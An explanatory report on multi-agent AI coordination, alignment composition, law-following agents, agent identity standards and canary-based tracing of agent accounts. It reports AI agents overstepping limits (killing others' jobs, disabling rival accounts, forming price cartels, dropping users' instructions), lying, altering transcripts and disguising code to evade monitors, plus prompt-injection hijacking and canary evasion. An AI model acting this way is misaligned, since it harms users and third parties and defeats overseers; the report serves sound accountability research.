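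The causes differed by setting. In the computing setting, many agents never acted. As teams grew from four agents to sixteen, the share that acted fell from 66% to 10% for Claude Sonnet 5 and from 82% to 25% for GPT-5.6 Sol. In the clinic, agents put urgent patients on a waiting list or booked them for a later day rather than move a routine appointment. In the group orders, one agent often placed the order before reading its messages. Another agent had sent it the request in at least 94% of completed orders, but the request had reached the ordering agent's working context in only 47% to 67%.

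The remedies also differed. Adding a lead agent improved the computing teams' results and, combined with an instruction to rank jobs by value, let Claude teams of four and eight beat the coordinator. For the group orders, letting only a lead check out made almost no difference. A software check that blocked checkout until the agent had read its messages worked much better. Among orders that had failed with Opus 5, 73% succeeded when rerun with the check, compared with 46% when rerun without it. In the clinic, it was enough to instruct each agent to book urgent patients the same day, act on information from other callers and finish the booking before ending the call. Success with Opus 5 rose to 95%, above the coordinator's 84%.

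The clinic result is good evidence for improving individual agents first. However, the agents had been deciding for themselves whether an urgent patient may displace a routine one, and the instructions settled that question. In the code queue, Opus 5 agents came close to the best result without a lead once they knew the release manager's order of priority. In both settings, the agents could follow a priority rule, but a person had to supply it.

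Paliskara and colleagues also found that individual users can be harmed even when the group's total value is high. In the computing setting, the OpenAI and Alibaba models killed or cut back other users' jobs without consent about four to seven times per run. Sonnet 5 did so about once every two runs, and Opus 5 never did. Runs with such interference usually achieved more total value than other runs of the same scenario. An agent aligned to the group's total might behave this way, but the user whose job it killed would probably not consider it aligned.

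The comparison with a coordinator also has a practical limit. An agent that sees every request can weigh them against each other, but competing companies may refuse to share one, and they may not want a common lead either.

Some miscoordination harms even the users whose agents cause it. Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026), in *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it*, had 50 GPT agents choose between two roads. When the researchers added one sentence warning that others might follow the same routing tip, the agents crowded onto one road and left the other nearly empty, and average travel time rose from 64 to 95 minutes. Any agent on the crowded road could have saved its user 69 minutes by switching. Unlike the ten senders, these agents failed their own users, so better reasoning could help without changing whom they serve. Two other model families shifted in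 the same direction but did not converge on one road.

Conflict is harder to train away. Anthropic gave three copies of the same model the job of rewriting one program, each in a different programming language, without telling them about each other. The agents assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose. They disabled each other's accounts and wrote programs that repeatedly shut down their rivals' work. Newer models handled this better, and 98% of runs with Mythos 5 ended in a truce. But in several runs the Mythos 5 agents agreed to hold a performance contest between the languages, and the losing agents abandoned their two users' instructions, though neither user had approved the contest. In many of the successful truces, the agents asked a person to intervene, which left the decision to someone entitled to make it.

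Anthropic's pricing experiment shows how agents that cooperate well can harm outsiders. Three to eight agents sold goods with the same wholesale cost, and each aimed to maximise its own profit. When they had a private channel, they agreed on minimum prices by the third round. Without a direct channel, they still used a public list to match each other's prices to the penny. Pierucci, Galisai and colleagues (2026), in *Institutional AI*, argue that audits of single agents cannot reveal this kind of drift, and propose enforced rules for the whole market.

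### Großmann's argument that alignment does not compose

Großmann, a researcher at the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence, argues from such evidence that if aligning a model is supposed to make it safe to deploy, the model must stay aligned when it interacts with other aligned systems. If developers then have to align the group separately, aligning its members did not guarantee that the group would be safe. The same problem arises when the group encounters other people, institutions and incentives, so alignment has to be established again at each level.

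He supports this with Shen and colleagues' results and several other experiments. De Marzo and colleagues found that agents that each had a default opinion conformed to one another until the population held the opposite view. Nakamura and colleagues gave agents a shared cooperative goal and no instruction to collude, but private conversations led some to pursue conflicting aims. Bajaj and colleagues found that changing the agents' speaking order could change a group's decision, even with identical models and prompts.

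Großmann concedes that these studies define alignment in different ways and that none shows its agents to have been perfectly aligned before they interacted. Someone who believes in alignment can therefore reply that the agents were flawed to begin with and that better training would have prevented the failures. Opus 4.5 did better than Opus 4.1 on two of Shen and colleagues' three sets of tasks, which supports that reply, but Srinivasan and colleagues later found large sepsis gaps with newer models, which counts against it.

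The ten-agent example supplies part of the missing evidence because it requires no flaw in any agent. Each agent serves its own user perfectly, yet every user ends up worse off. But this shows that aligning each agent is not enough only when "aligned" means serving the agent's own user. If it means serving everyone affected, the ten agents would refuse to send, and the group would do well. Even then, agents with perfect motives could choose the same road if none knew what the others would do. Full information and a shared concern for everyone would together remove most of the problem, but agents that represent competing strangers are unlikely to have either.

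Großmann warns that if people treat every harmful outcome as proof of misalignment, the word becomes a label for failure in general, which risks settling by definition the dispute over whether alignment is sufficient. Harm is an unreliable sign of misalignment, since aligned agents can cause it by accident and misaligned agents may not cause any. He proposes judging an agent against a target fixed beforehand, much as negligence law judges an action by what a person could have known at the time. Experiments can then test the claim that alignment is insufficient.

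Großmann also argues that nearly perfect alignment may not be enough at scale. An agent that misbehaves once in 10,000 tasks would do so about 100 times in a million, and the damage from one failure can spread to other agents. He wants alignment research to accompany political and institutional measures, and warns against delaying those measures until someone solves alignment.

### Training for cooperation and aligning the group

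One response is to train agents to care about the other people their actions affect. Paliskara and colleagues suggest research on training agents to consider the welfare of other agents and their users. In the ten-agent example, this would work if every agent gave enough weight to strangers' losses. Anthropic's experiments suggest that models can learn some of the skills involved. In a project to build a computer game, its older models often abandoned conflicting pieces of code, while Sonnet 5 agents worked on the same files and still completed most of their contributions.

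Cooperative agents can be exploited, though. If nine of the ten agents refuse to send and one sends, the sender's user gains 0.8 and each of the other users loses 0.2. Training alone does not remove the incentive for users who notice this to choose an agent that sends, or for developers to sell one.

Training for interaction can also create new problems. Anderson, a research strategist at the Cooperative AI Foundation, notes that OpenAI attributes some of its agents' deference to one another to training under a coordinating agent. Competitive training carries the opposite risk. Claude lied, formed illegal cartels and refused to pay refunds in a simulated business competition after Anthropic trained it on business tasks and on resisting hostile agents. The behaviour disappeared when Anthropic left this training out of Opus 4.8. Rewarding agents for their individual contribution to a team might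 encourage them to claim credit falsely or hide their work from the rest of the team. Developers therefore want agents to cooperate with the right parties for the right purposes, which depend on the situation.

Another response is to align the group itself. Srinivasan and colleagues' safety lead is a small example, and it worked in most of their tests. Großmann accepts that aligning groups is an important extension but thinks it only moves the problem, since the group will then interact with other groups. That doesn't make group alignment useless, just as testing a part is still useful when engineers must also test the machine that contains it. The more serious difficulty is that group alignment needs someone who can observe and change the whole group. It also needs its own tests, because agents that each accept correction can collectively resist it, according to a result by Agrawal, Ebadian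 and Hammond that Anderson cites.

### Agents that follow the law

O'Keefe and colleagues instead propose that agents should be loyal to their principals but refuse to break the law for them. The law would place duties directly on AI agents, and would require agents in high-stakes uses such as government to be designed to follow the law. O'Keefe and colleagues think models can now read and reason about ordinary legal texts, which makes it unnecessary to translate a few legal rules into computer code, as earlier scholars imagined doing. They expect agents to consult lawyers in hard cases.

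O'Keefe and colleagues compare three kinds of alignment. An intent-aligned agent does what its principal wants, including committing crimes if the principal wants that. A value-aligned agent also observes moral limits, which its developer usually chooses. Many people object when a company's values override a user's lawful request, as they did in 2024 when Google's Gemini refused to draw white couples but drew couples of other races. A law-aligned agent instead observes limits set by public institutions, which O'Keefe and colleagues consider more legitimate than limits chosen by a developer.

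The proposal addresses the malicious operator more directly than the other replies do. O'Keefe and colleagues write that an agent without inherent respect for the law could make an ideal accomplice. It would not betray its principal for a lighter sentence, its memory might be erasable, and it could destroy or fabricate evidence. If most agents refused such work, they argue, the state could spend less on policing and have fewer reasons to intrude on people's privacy. The law also settles some disputes between principals, because an agent could refuse an order that violates someone else's rights.

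But a customer who wants an accomplice has no reason to buy a law-abiding agent. O'Keefe and colleagues accept that each legal limit hinders the principal's goals, and they expect some people to choose agents that will break the law for them unless legal measures prevent it. They also acknowledge that current training cannot guarantee that an agent will follow the law. A counterparty would still need a way to check that the agent it is dealing with does.

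Existing law also leaves gaps. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) points out that some actions are harmless when people take them but harmful at the speed and scale of AI. No law forbids sending one extra request, for example. Competition law mainly targets agreements between sellers, so it would rule out the price floors that Anthropic's agents negotiated in private, but it might not reach agents that simply match a public price. Many laws also depend on a person's intent, a concept that is hard to apply to an AI system. O'Keefe and colleagues think courts could find workable substitutes but do not settle on one. The Institute for Law & AI's *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* (2026) summarises an August 2025 discussion among more than forty scholars without claiming a consensus.

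### Why outside mechanisms need honest agents

The last reply is that the outside mechanisms also depend on agents being honest. Identity systems, monitors and courts all work from records, and agents produce many of them. If agents falsify those records, the outside mechanisms fail too. The investigators of the Hugging Face attack, for example, learned that agents had altered some of the transcripts they were reading.

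Experiments have produced similar behaviour in more ordinary settings. Paliskara and colleagues found that agents made at least one baseless claim about a person in 58% of group orders and bookings handled by Opus 5 teams and 53% of those handled by Sonnet 5 teams. The exact figures are uncertain because Opus 5 judged the claims for both sets of teams, including its own, and the researchers did not check its judgements against human ones. In Anthropic's conflict over programming languages, an Opus 4.6 agent planned to make its Rust program report that it was written in TypeScript, so that a rival's monitoring program would leave it alone. Other agents disguised harmful code as a competitor's work, so an investigator who trusted the false attribution would have blamed the wrong agent.

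Designers can reduce this dependence by keeping records where agents cannot edit them. A payment service can record a charge without the shopping agent's help, and a checkout can ask the shopper directly for approval. Paliskara and colleagues' check on unread messages works this way, because the software itself tracks which messages it has delivered. But the check cannot make the agent give those messages proper weight. An outside log alone also cannot show why an agent acted or what it left out of a report. That requires an honest account from the agent or other evidence.

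Oversight may depend more on well-aligned agents as agents take over the work. O'Keefe and colleagues expect that people will eventually be unable to judge what capable AI systems are doing without help from other AI systems they trust. A regulator in that position would need well-aligned agents to run the mechanisms meant to catch badly aligned ones.

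## Identifying agents and those responsible for them

A shop that receives an order from an unknown agent needs to know who is responsible for the order, whether the agent is fit to place it, and which of many running copies of the agent sent it. The agent's own claims are poor evidence on these points. Chan and colleagues propose a separate kind of evidence for each. Identity binding links the agent to a legal identity, a certificate gives assurance about the agent's properties, and an agent ID distinguishes one instance from the others.

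### How the three parts fit together

The strength of identity binding depends on the identity to which an agent is bound. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) lists several possibilities, including an email account, a work account and a more robust digital identity. Anyone can open an email account under a false name, so it may not help an injured person find who is responsible. Weak identities also let one person pose as many. Chan and colleagues mention someone who defrauded Spotify of millions of dollars by generating music and creating fake accounts to stream it.

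An agent may need links to more than one identity. If an employee uses an agent at work, the manager who reviews its actions and the company may share responsibility for them.

A certificate is a signed claim about an agent. It might list the tools the agent can use, state how much the agent may do without human approval, or confirm that it deletes sensitive information after use. The claim could come from the user, the company that deploys the agent or an outside auditor. South and colleagues give an example of the harm a certificate could prevent. A doctor uses an agent that can read only text. The agent logs in to a medical portal with ordinary credentials and receives a patient's file, which includes a specialist's video assessment. It bases its diagnosis on the text alone, and the doctor overlooks its standard warning that it did not use all the information. A certificate showing that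 the agent could not process video would have allowed the portal to request a human review.

The portal would have to confirm that the claim is true and that the certificate belongs to this agent. Cryptography can help with the second, but the first requires trusting whoever issued the certificate. The agent may also change after the issuer tests it, for example if its user adds a tool, so certificates need expiry dates and a way to cancel them. Some claims go beyond what anyone can currently establish. For instance, Chan and colleagues doubt that a certificate could usefully say whether an agent will ever break a safety rule.

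An agent ID identifies a particular instance of an agent, and can also carry the agent's certificates and a link to the person responsible for it. Existing identifiers do this badly. Several users can share an internet address, and the address can change. A login token works at only one service, so it cannot be used to connect an agent's activity at two services or to link a sub-agent to the agent that created it.

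*OpenID Connect for Agents (OIDC-A) 1.0* (2025), a proposed standard, includes a sample ID for an email assistant. The ID lists the underlying model, its provider, and separate identifiers for the agent instance and the user who authorised it. It also lists the agent's permissions, which are to read and draft emails and view a calendar, and it expires after 24 hours.

The three parts are much less useful alone. A certificate without an ID could belong to any agent, and an injured person can't use an ID without a bound identity to find out who is responsible.

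### Delegating a £200 budget

Identifying an agent does not establish what it is allowed to do, so South and colleagues propose credentials that also record the user's permission. Their design extends OAuth 2.0 and OpenID Connect, the protocols that let people log in to one website with an account from another.

1. The user logs in to an identity provider, such as Google, which issues a signed token that represents the user. A signature here is a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce but that others can check.
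2. The user registers the agent with the provider. The agent receives its own token, which contains its ID and any information about its abilities. A company that supplies agents could do this automatically.
3. The user signs a delegation token that lets the agent spend up to £200 on camping equipment until Friday. It contains digital fingerprints of the first two tokens, so nobody can attach it to another user or agent. It also gives an address where a shop can ask whether the user has cancelled it.
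4. The agent creates a sub-agent to find a lamp and signs a credential that lets it spend up to £50 until Thursday. This credential refers back to the delegation token.
5. The sub-agent orders a £42 lamp and presents the whole chain of credentials. The shop checks the signatures and dates, and confirms that no agent has passed on more authority than it received. The price is within the £50 limit, which is within the £200 limit. The shop then asks whether the delegation token is still valid, and accepts the order.
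6. The user decides not to go camping and cancels the delegation token. The sub-agent's credential depends on that token, so the next shop that asks will turn both agents away.

The sub-agent's credential applies South and colleagues' principle that an agent should pass on its own limits when it delegates work. When agents communicate in ordinary language, South and colleagues suggest that the second agent restate its limits in a structured form for the user or the first agent to approve. The second agent can then provide a receipt for what it did.

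Cancelling the credential in this example stops new orders but does not return the lamp. It also works only if shops check whether the credential is still valid. South and colleagues note that a service could accept a delegation token more quickly by skipping the full login procedure, but with some loss of assurance that the token is current. If a credential lasts 24 hours, as the sample ID does, a shop that never checks could accept it for most of a day after the user cancels it.

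| Subject | What the shop learns | What the shop does not learn |
|---|---|---|
| User | The identity provider recognises the person who granted the authority | The person's name, if the provider uses a pseudonym |
| Agents | Which agent received the £200 limit and which received the £50 limit | Whether either agent is competent, or whether someone has manipulated it |
| Money | The lamp costs less than the sub-agent's limit | How much the agents have spent elsewhere |
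| Purpose | The user wanted camping equipment | Whether the user would want this lamp |

Signatures alone cannot enforce a budget, because the shop cannot tell how much has already been spent. The agent could create ten sub-agents and give each a £50 credential. Every credential would pass the shop's check, because £50 is below the £200 limit, yet together the sub-agents could spend £500. One sub-agent could also exceed its own £50 limit by buying a £42 lamp from each of several shops. To enforce the total, someone has to keep a running count, which a payment service could do if every purchase went through it.

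The chain does let the shop distinguish the user from the agents. *AI Identity* (2026), a review of standards for agents, explains that agents using ordinary OAuth may replay the user's token, so the shop sees only the user. An "on-behalf-of" token avoids this. The agent sends its own credential and the user's token to an authorisation server, which returns a new token with separate fields for the user and the agent. An investigator can later tell whether the user or the agent placed an order.

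In the shirt sale described earlier, the retailer could have rejected the order if the agent's delegation token had allowed it to search but not to buy.

South and colleagues suggest that a language model translate the user's instructions into such limits, written as formal rules, which the user then reviews. They favour rules about resources, such as files and accounts, because ordinary software can enforce them without interpreting language. A £200 spending cap is easy to enforce, unlike the instruction "buy a lamp that will survive heavy rain". The translation may also contain mistakes that the user misses.

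Asking the user to approve each purchase would catch some of those mistakes, but people who receive too many requests start approving them without reading them. *Back to the Future*, a blog post from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), compares this to an attack in which criminals keep sending a victim login requests until the victim accepts one.

### The registry proposed in August 2026

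A shop can check a chain of credentials without knowing the user's name, but somebody needs to know it in case the agent causes harm. Hadfield, Hendrycks and Wu (2026) describe a design for this that came out of a workshop they held with 25 people from universities, AI companies, regulators and standards bodies.

In this design, an independent registry records the person or company responsible for each agent and gives the agent "pairwise pseudonymous identifiers", meaning that each counterparty sees a different identifier for the same agent. The lamp shop might know an agent as K7 while a tent shop knows it as Q2. Neither identifier reveals the owner's name, and the shops cannot match the two, though a delivery address might still identify the customer.

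The registry also stores an agent profile. Hadfield and colleagues want every profile to include a "bill of materials" that lists the models the agent uses, the tests they have undergone and the company that provides the agent. A profile would also name the principal, describe what the agent may do and record who approved it. Other fields, such as the agent's goal, could vary by industry. The agent can decide whether to let a counterparty see the profile.

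Counterparties choose how much to check. A shop selling a £5 torch might not check identity at all, while the tent shop might confirm that the agent is in the registry. A bank asked to transfer a large sum could demand the principal's name and proof of authority. Hadfield and colleagues suggest stricter requirements for opening bank accounts, renting AI chips and making biological materials.

A neutral third party, like the trusted intermediary Chan and colleagues suggest, could hold the most sensitive data and release it only through legal process after an agent had caused harm. If the tent shop lost money to a fraudulent order, it could take the code Q2 to a court and ask for the name behind it. This arrangement works better for serious harm than for small losses, since few people would go to court over a £42 lamp.

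Hadfield and colleagues think companies could start building the system from existing and proposed standards, without a new law or government body. But because each shop sees a different code, the lamp shop could ban K7 for fraud and the tent shop would still see only Q2, with no sign of trouble. Chan and colleagues value agent IDs partly because investigators could use them to connect incidents at different companies. The registry could make that connection itself, but only if shops report incidents to it and its rules let it warn others.

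### Agents that copy, split and merge

Identity systems for people rely on each person remaining a single individual. But an operator can copy an AI agent, split it into different versions or merge it with another agent, and Hadfield and colleagues say an ID system for agents must handle all three cases.

Suppose an operator makes nine copies of a registered agent, including its secret key. Ten instances can now identify themselves to the lamp shop as K7, and the shop cannot tell which one placed an order. Cancelling the key would stop all ten, even if nine had done nothing wrong. The operator could instead give each copy its own key and ID, and the registry could record that they share an origin. The shop could then block one copy, though it might still want to know about the others, since copies share defects.

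If an agent splits into two versions and one later receives new tools, a certificate issued before the split may be true of only one of them. When agents belonging to two companies merge, either company might not have approved everything the combined agent can do. A cautious registry would treat the merged agent as new and ask both companies to authorise it.

Hadfield and colleagues argue that an ID system should track each agent's ancestry and permissions, and should work for agents that exist for 20 milliseconds or 20 years, but they do not specify how. The shortest-lived agents might stop existing before a central registry could enrol them. A registered agent could instead issue credentials to its own sub-agents, as in the camping example, so that the registry would only have to record the parent. But investigators would then depend on the parent's records to find out which sub-agent did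 what.

### Standards in late 2026

Standards bodies have started work on these problems but not solved them. NIST's *AI Agent Standards Initiative* (February 2026) supports industry-led standards, open protocols for agents, and research into agent identity and security. The guidelines it produces are voluntary.

In the same month, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, proposed a NIST project to demonstrate how organisations could apply existing identity standards to agents. They asked the public what information an agent's identity must include, whether it should last beyond a single task, and how an agent could prove its authority for a specific action. They also asked how to keep records of agents' actions that nobody can secretly alter.

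The project would begin with agents inside organisations, such as those that manage calendars, analyse security data or write software. Booth and colleagues leave external agents from untrusted sources for possible later work. This limit makes the project easier, because an organisation can control both its agents and the systems they use. But it excludes cases such as a retailer receiving an order from a stranger's agent. *Back to the Future* acknowledges that consumers' agents are harder to identify, and reports that efforts to give these agents credentials linked to their users are at an early stage.

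The proposal drew more than 600 formal responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026), the abstract of a NIST talk scheduled for 10 November. The abstract still describes the demonstration project as "planned". NIST has made more progress on credentials. In September, it announced final guidelines on protecting access tokens from misuse (NIST, 2026). The guidelines cover how to issue, verify and revoke tokens, according to *NIST and CISA finalize token security guidance for federal cloud systems* (Jadhav, 2026).

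The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops many of the internet's technical standards, is working on related problems. *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?* (Flanagan, 2026) describes discussions at the IETF's recent meeting in San Francisco. A joint session of the groups responsible for OAuth and for identifying software across several systems exposed a confusion in existing practice between the identity of a piece of software and that of one running instance. A separate session covered delegation by agents and tracing their interactions. It was a "Birds of a Feather" session, which the IETF uses to explore a topic, often before deciding whether to set up a working group.

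Passing authority from one agent to another is among the least settled parts of identifying agents and those responsible for them. *Back to the Future* describes Transaction Tokens, a specification meant to carry authority along a chain of people and agents and narrow it at each step. But Forkast, a news site, reports in its glossary that no standards body had ratified a solution by mid-2026. In the camping example, a shop that can check the user's £200 token may therefore have no standard way to check the sub-agent's £50 credential.

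It is also unclear how many agents identify themselves in practice. Hadfield and colleagues cite a July 2026 report by the internet company Cloudflare, which found that more than half of internet traffic was non-human and that requests from AI agents had risen by more than 1,700%. Those figures do not measure what share of agents carry a verifiable ID. That share is hard to measure because an agent that logs in with its user's password can look like the user.

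### Privacy and anonymity

The information used to hold an agent accountable can also reveal private details about its user. Flanagan compares a person who browses several airline websites with one who sends an agent to find a flight. The agent's instructions might mention a medical condition, a budget and a job interview that the person's employer does not know about. If services can connect that agent's activities with those of the person's other agents, they can learn far more than browsing records would show.

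The identity provider poses a similar risk, because in South and colleagues' main design it handles each login and could track a user's agents across every service they visit. South and colleagues suggest using different pseudonyms at different services, and the workshop later suggested the same.

Another option is verifiable credentials, signed claims that the holder can present without going through a central provider. The holder can reveal just one fact, such as permission to spend £50. But South and colleagues warn that these credentials would need more work to match the established systems for renewing and cancelling tokens.

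Chan and colleagues add that less anonymity can endanger people's safety and discourage whistleblowers. Attackers could also use leaked activity records to find valuable agents and plant malicious instructions on the websites those agents visit. They therefore do not think every agent needs a link to a legal identity. Flanagan points out that a service can sometimes confirm an agent's authority without knowing who granted it. The lamp shop may need only a valid payment and permission to buy, whereas a bank opening an account has good reason to ask for a name.

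### Stolen credentials and manipulated agents

Credentials protect a service only while the right agent holds them. Many people now share their passwords with agents, according to *Back to the Future*, so services attribute the agents' actions to the users. Many agents also carry bearer tokens, which work for anyone who presents them, and their owners often leave these tokens unprotected in settings files and logs. The agents that attacked Hugging Face used credentials they had found exposed online.

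A technique called proof of possession makes stolen tokens much less useful. The issuer ties each token to a secret key, and the agent must sign its requests with that key. A thief who copies the sub-agent's token from a log but not its key cannot spend the £50.

The technique does not help if an attacker takes control of the agent itself. Hidden instructions on a web page might cause the real sub-agent to order a £42 lamp for the attacker's address. The sub-agent would have the right key and every signature in the chain would be valid, so the shop would correctly identify the agent and the person responsible for it, but neither would have intended the purchase. The credential's limit would still cap the sub-agent's spending if someone counted its purchases. South and colleagues favour strict limits on resources partly because they still work when an agent is misaligned or has been tricked.

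### Certifiers that do not check

A certificate is also only as reliable as the certifier's checks. TRUSTe, now called TrustARC, sold privacy seals to websites and claimed to verify their privacy policies. Chan and colleagues cite Connolly and colleagues (2014), who found that TRUSTe often made no checks, and Edelman (2009), who found that sites with the seal were significantly less trustworthy than sites without it.

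Edelman's result is an example of adverse selection. A seal helps a site more if visitors would otherwise distrust it, so untrustworthy sites have a stronger reason to apply. If the certifier accepts every applicant, the sites with the seal are less trustworthy than average.

A hypothetical example shows how careful a certifier of agents would need to be. Suppose 100 of 1,000 operators are dishonest. Half of them and a fifth of the 900 honest operators apply for a certificate, so the certifier has 50 dishonest applicants and 180 honest ones. It accepts all the honest applicants and rejects some of the dishonest ones.

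| Share of dishonest applicants rejected | Dishonest share of certified operators | Dishonest share of uncertified operators |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 21.7% | 6.5% |
| 60% | 10.0% | 10.0% |
| 90% | 2.7% | 11.7% |

If the certifier does no checks, a shop that prefers certified agents is more than three times as likely to meet a dishonest operator. The certificate is uninformative when the certifier rejects 60% of dishonest applicants, and becomes useful only above that level. This threshold depends on how much more likely dishonest operators are to apply than honest ones. If both groups applied at the same rate, any checking would make the certificate informative.

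The TRUSTe evidence concerns websites' privacy practices, and certifiers of agents might do better. But an agent's behaviour is harder to test than a written policy, and certifiers may face the same temptation to be lenient if the companies they certify pay their fees. Chan and colleagues recommend overseeing certifiers and requiring them to disclose how they make their checks. A regulator could also test a random sample of certified agents and publish each certifier's failure rate, so that shops know which certifiers to trust.

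### Operators who stay outside the system

Automatic registration could cover careless operators, but malicious ones can still avoid registering or use a stolen identity. Hadfield and colleagues also worry about agents that have no human principal and run on poorly monitored computers.

Many services cannot easily refuse agents that have no ID. Chan and colleagues point out that a service may also deal with ordinary software, which has no such IDs, and that requiring IDs for all software might be unworkable. If the service exempts ordinary software, an agent can pretend to be an ordinary program or a person. Tests to tell agents from people may help for a while, but only as long as the two behave differently.

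The workshop's design makes checks optional, so an unregistered agent can still operate wherever nobody asks for an ID. For instance, it can message victims without buying from a shop that checks. Requirements are more effective at services that an operator cannot easily avoid, such as banks, although Hadfield and colleagues warn that strict payment controls could push agents towards less regulated systems. When an agent without an ID harms someone, investigators have to work backwards from the traces it leaves.

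## Tracing a harmful action to an account

The traces an agent leaves rarely lead to the account behind it. Suppose a scam agent befriends people on a dating app and then asks them for money. A victim has the agent's messages, while the model vendor has logged the conversation under a customer's account but does not know anyone has complained. Chocron and colleagues propose that someone place a distinctive signal, which they call a canary, in what the agent reads, so that the vendor can search its logs for the signal and find the account.

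### Why other clues stop short of the account

An internet address shows which computer contacted the victim. That may be a rented server or, as in the attack on Hugging Face, somebody else's application. A login shows which account the agent used on the dating app, but a scammer can open one under a false name. Neither shows which vendor hosts the model or which of its customers is responsible.

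Text watermarks do not identify the account either. A watermark is a pattern that a model adds to its writing, for example by slightly favouring some words over others. At best, it shows which model wrote the scammer's messages. Fingerprinting, which identifies a model from its answers to chosen questions, has the same limit, because many customers share one model. Only the vendor's records connect a session to an account. To find the right record, the vendor needs something to search for, and an outsider can supply it by controlling what the agent reads.

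Investigators can already trace individual agents by combining platform records, server logs, payment trails and court orders. Chocron and colleagues accept this but argue that the process is too slow for large numbers of incidents, because each one needs its own investigation across several companies. They compare the problem to reports of software flaws, which rose 263% between 2020 and 2025. NIST processed a record number of reports in 2025, yet its backlog kept growing. The comparison shows that manual review can fall behind, but it doesn't show how many agent incidents there will be.

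A vendor has already found an account from the text of a conversation. *Eight (or so) Questions to Ask about the ChatGPT Warrant* (Pfefferkorn, 2025) describes a US investigation into websites that shared child sexual abuse material. A site administrator told an undercover officer that he used ChatGPT, and shared some of his prompts and its replies. Investigators obtained a warrant requiring OpenAI to find the account behind them, and OpenAI apparently supplied a spreadsheet of data. Investigators in this case relied on a person volunteering the text, whereas with a canary they can supply it themselves.

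### From canary to account in four steps

The protocol has four steps. It needs an accountable organisation, such as a police force or a platform's abuse team, to act for the victim as the "authority".

1. **Place the canaries.** The authority puts canaries in something the agent will read. In the dating scam, police could take over the victim's side of the conversation and include canaries in their replies. If nobody can contact the agent, the authority can leave canaries where it expects the agent to go, such as in a file that records when something opens it.
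2. **Send a narrow time window.** The authority notes when the agent read the canaries. It sends the vendor the canaries and a short period around that moment, with some allowance for delays and inaccurate clocks. If it does not know which vendor hosts the model, it asks several.
3. **Search the logs.** The vendor checks every session that was active in the window, where a session is a connected series of calls to the model, such as one conversation. It counts how many of the canaries appear in each.
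4. **Return ranked candidates.** The vendor lists the sessions that contain enough canaries, with the best matches first. It can then warn or suspend the customers concerned, or pass the candidates to the authority for investigation.

The vendor runs the search internally, so the authority does not see unrelated conversations. Unlike an ID scheme, the protocol does not require agents to register beforehand.

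The simplest canary is an exact piece of text, such as the reference code RMA-7T4Q19 in a message to customer support, which the vendor then searches for in its logs. Any sufficiently long passage that the agent has read also works if it is unique within the time window. So a victim who has kept their own messages may already have usable canaries, even if the agent has stopped replying. Hugging Face, which waited a week for OpenAI to recognise its own agents, might have sent vendors unusual file names that the agents had read.

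Ordinary processing can alter or remove exact text. Speech-recognition software may transcribe a code incorrectly, and an agent may replace the early part of a long conversation with a summary. A meaning-based canary is a property of the content that survives these changes, such as a caller's anger, a web page's purpose or a habit of opening messages with rhetorical questions. The vendor finds these properties in its logs with a classifier, a program trained to recognise them.

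Many people are angry or ask rhetorical questions, so a single property like these cannot identify a session. The authority therefore draws a secret set *K* of *k* properties at random from a longer list. The vendor counts a session as a match if it finds at least *m* of them, that is, if |*F* ∩ *K*| ≥ *m*, where *F* is the set of properties it finds in the session.

For example, suppose the classifier detects each planted property in 90% of marked sessions and wrongly reports it in 10% of unmarked sessions. If the properties occur independently, requiring at least three of five to match would identify 99.1% of marked sessions and only 0.9% of unmarked ones. A marked session can still match if two of the five properties are lost.

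### Tests on conversation, web and cyber agents

Exact-text canaries worked almost perfectly when the operator did not try to evade them. Chocron and colleagues recovered every code they placed in conversations and in the web servers that a hacking agent read. On ordinary web pages, recovery depended on where they put the code and how the agent processed the page. When a language model first extracted the page's content, each of the eight most durable kinds of visible canary survived more than 60% of the time. But exact text offers little protection against a malicious operator, so the remaining tests used meaning-based canaries.

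The conversation test used 200,000 twelve-message conversations written by a small open-weight model. The possible canaries were 30 writing habits, such as giving needlessly precise figures or naming specific streets. A language model rewrote the user's messages to include the chosen habits. For the web test, the researchers added properties such as "small local business" or "niche hobby" to pages from Common Crawl, a public web archive. In the cyber test, an agent tried to break into 15 purpose-built websites whose pages contained the same kinds of properties.

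The table gives the results with five canaries. The false-match rate is the share of unmarked sessions or pages that met the rule by chance. The last two columns show how often the search still worked when an operator tried to evade it, first without knowing the list of possible canaries and then knowing the list but not the secret selection.

| Agent | Canaries required | False matches | Found, no evasion | Found, evasion without the list | Found, evasion with the list |
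|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation | 3 of 5 | 1.5% | 96.4% | 83.1% | 19.2% |
| Web | 4 of 5 | 10.6% | 96.9% | 96.2% | 93.9% |
| Cyber | 4 of 5 | 3.6% | 96.4% | 92.9% | 71.4% |

Conversations were by far the weakest case, probably because short messages carry each property in fewer places than a web page does. This is a serious problem for tracing scams, which often take place in conversation. More canaries help; with nine in each conversation and four required, the vendor still found 47% when the operator knew the list.

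Evasion also has drawbacks for the operator. In separate cyber tests, it cut the agent's success rate from 39% to 17% with six canaries and from 31% to 9% with seven. An operator who also knew the matching rule could avoid every match, but would lose 84.0% of ordinary conversations, 45.9% of ordinary web pages or 42.7% of ordinary cyber sessions. These losses come from stricter settings with seven or nine canaries, so they do not measure the losses from the evasion in the table.

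The false-match rates depend on the threshold. Requiring all five canaries on web pages would cut false matches from 10.6% to 2.0%, but the vendor would find only 86.3% of marked pages. The cyber rate is imprecise because it comes from only 150 unmarked sessions, so a single extra match would raise it by about 0.7 percentage points. Chocron and colleagues chose the cyber detector's sensitivity after seeing the results, so those results may be better than they would be on new data.

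The marked examples in the web and cyber tests were longer than the unmarked ones, which gave the classifier more text to find the properties in. No comparison used examples of equal length, so some of the apparent success may be due to length. No test used a vendor's real logs. Real users write in more varied ways than one small model does, so vendors would need to measure false matches on their own traffic before relying on these rates.

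### What a match proves

At a given false-match rate, the number of innocent matches depends on how many sessions the vendor searches. Suppose 100,000 innocent sessions were active in the time window. With a false-match rate of 1.5%, about 1,500 of them would match, compared with at most one session belonging to the scam agent. Even if the scam session were certain to match, fewer than one match in 1,000 would be the right one. A 1.5% false-match rate therefore doesn't mean that a matching customer is 98.5% likely to be guilty.

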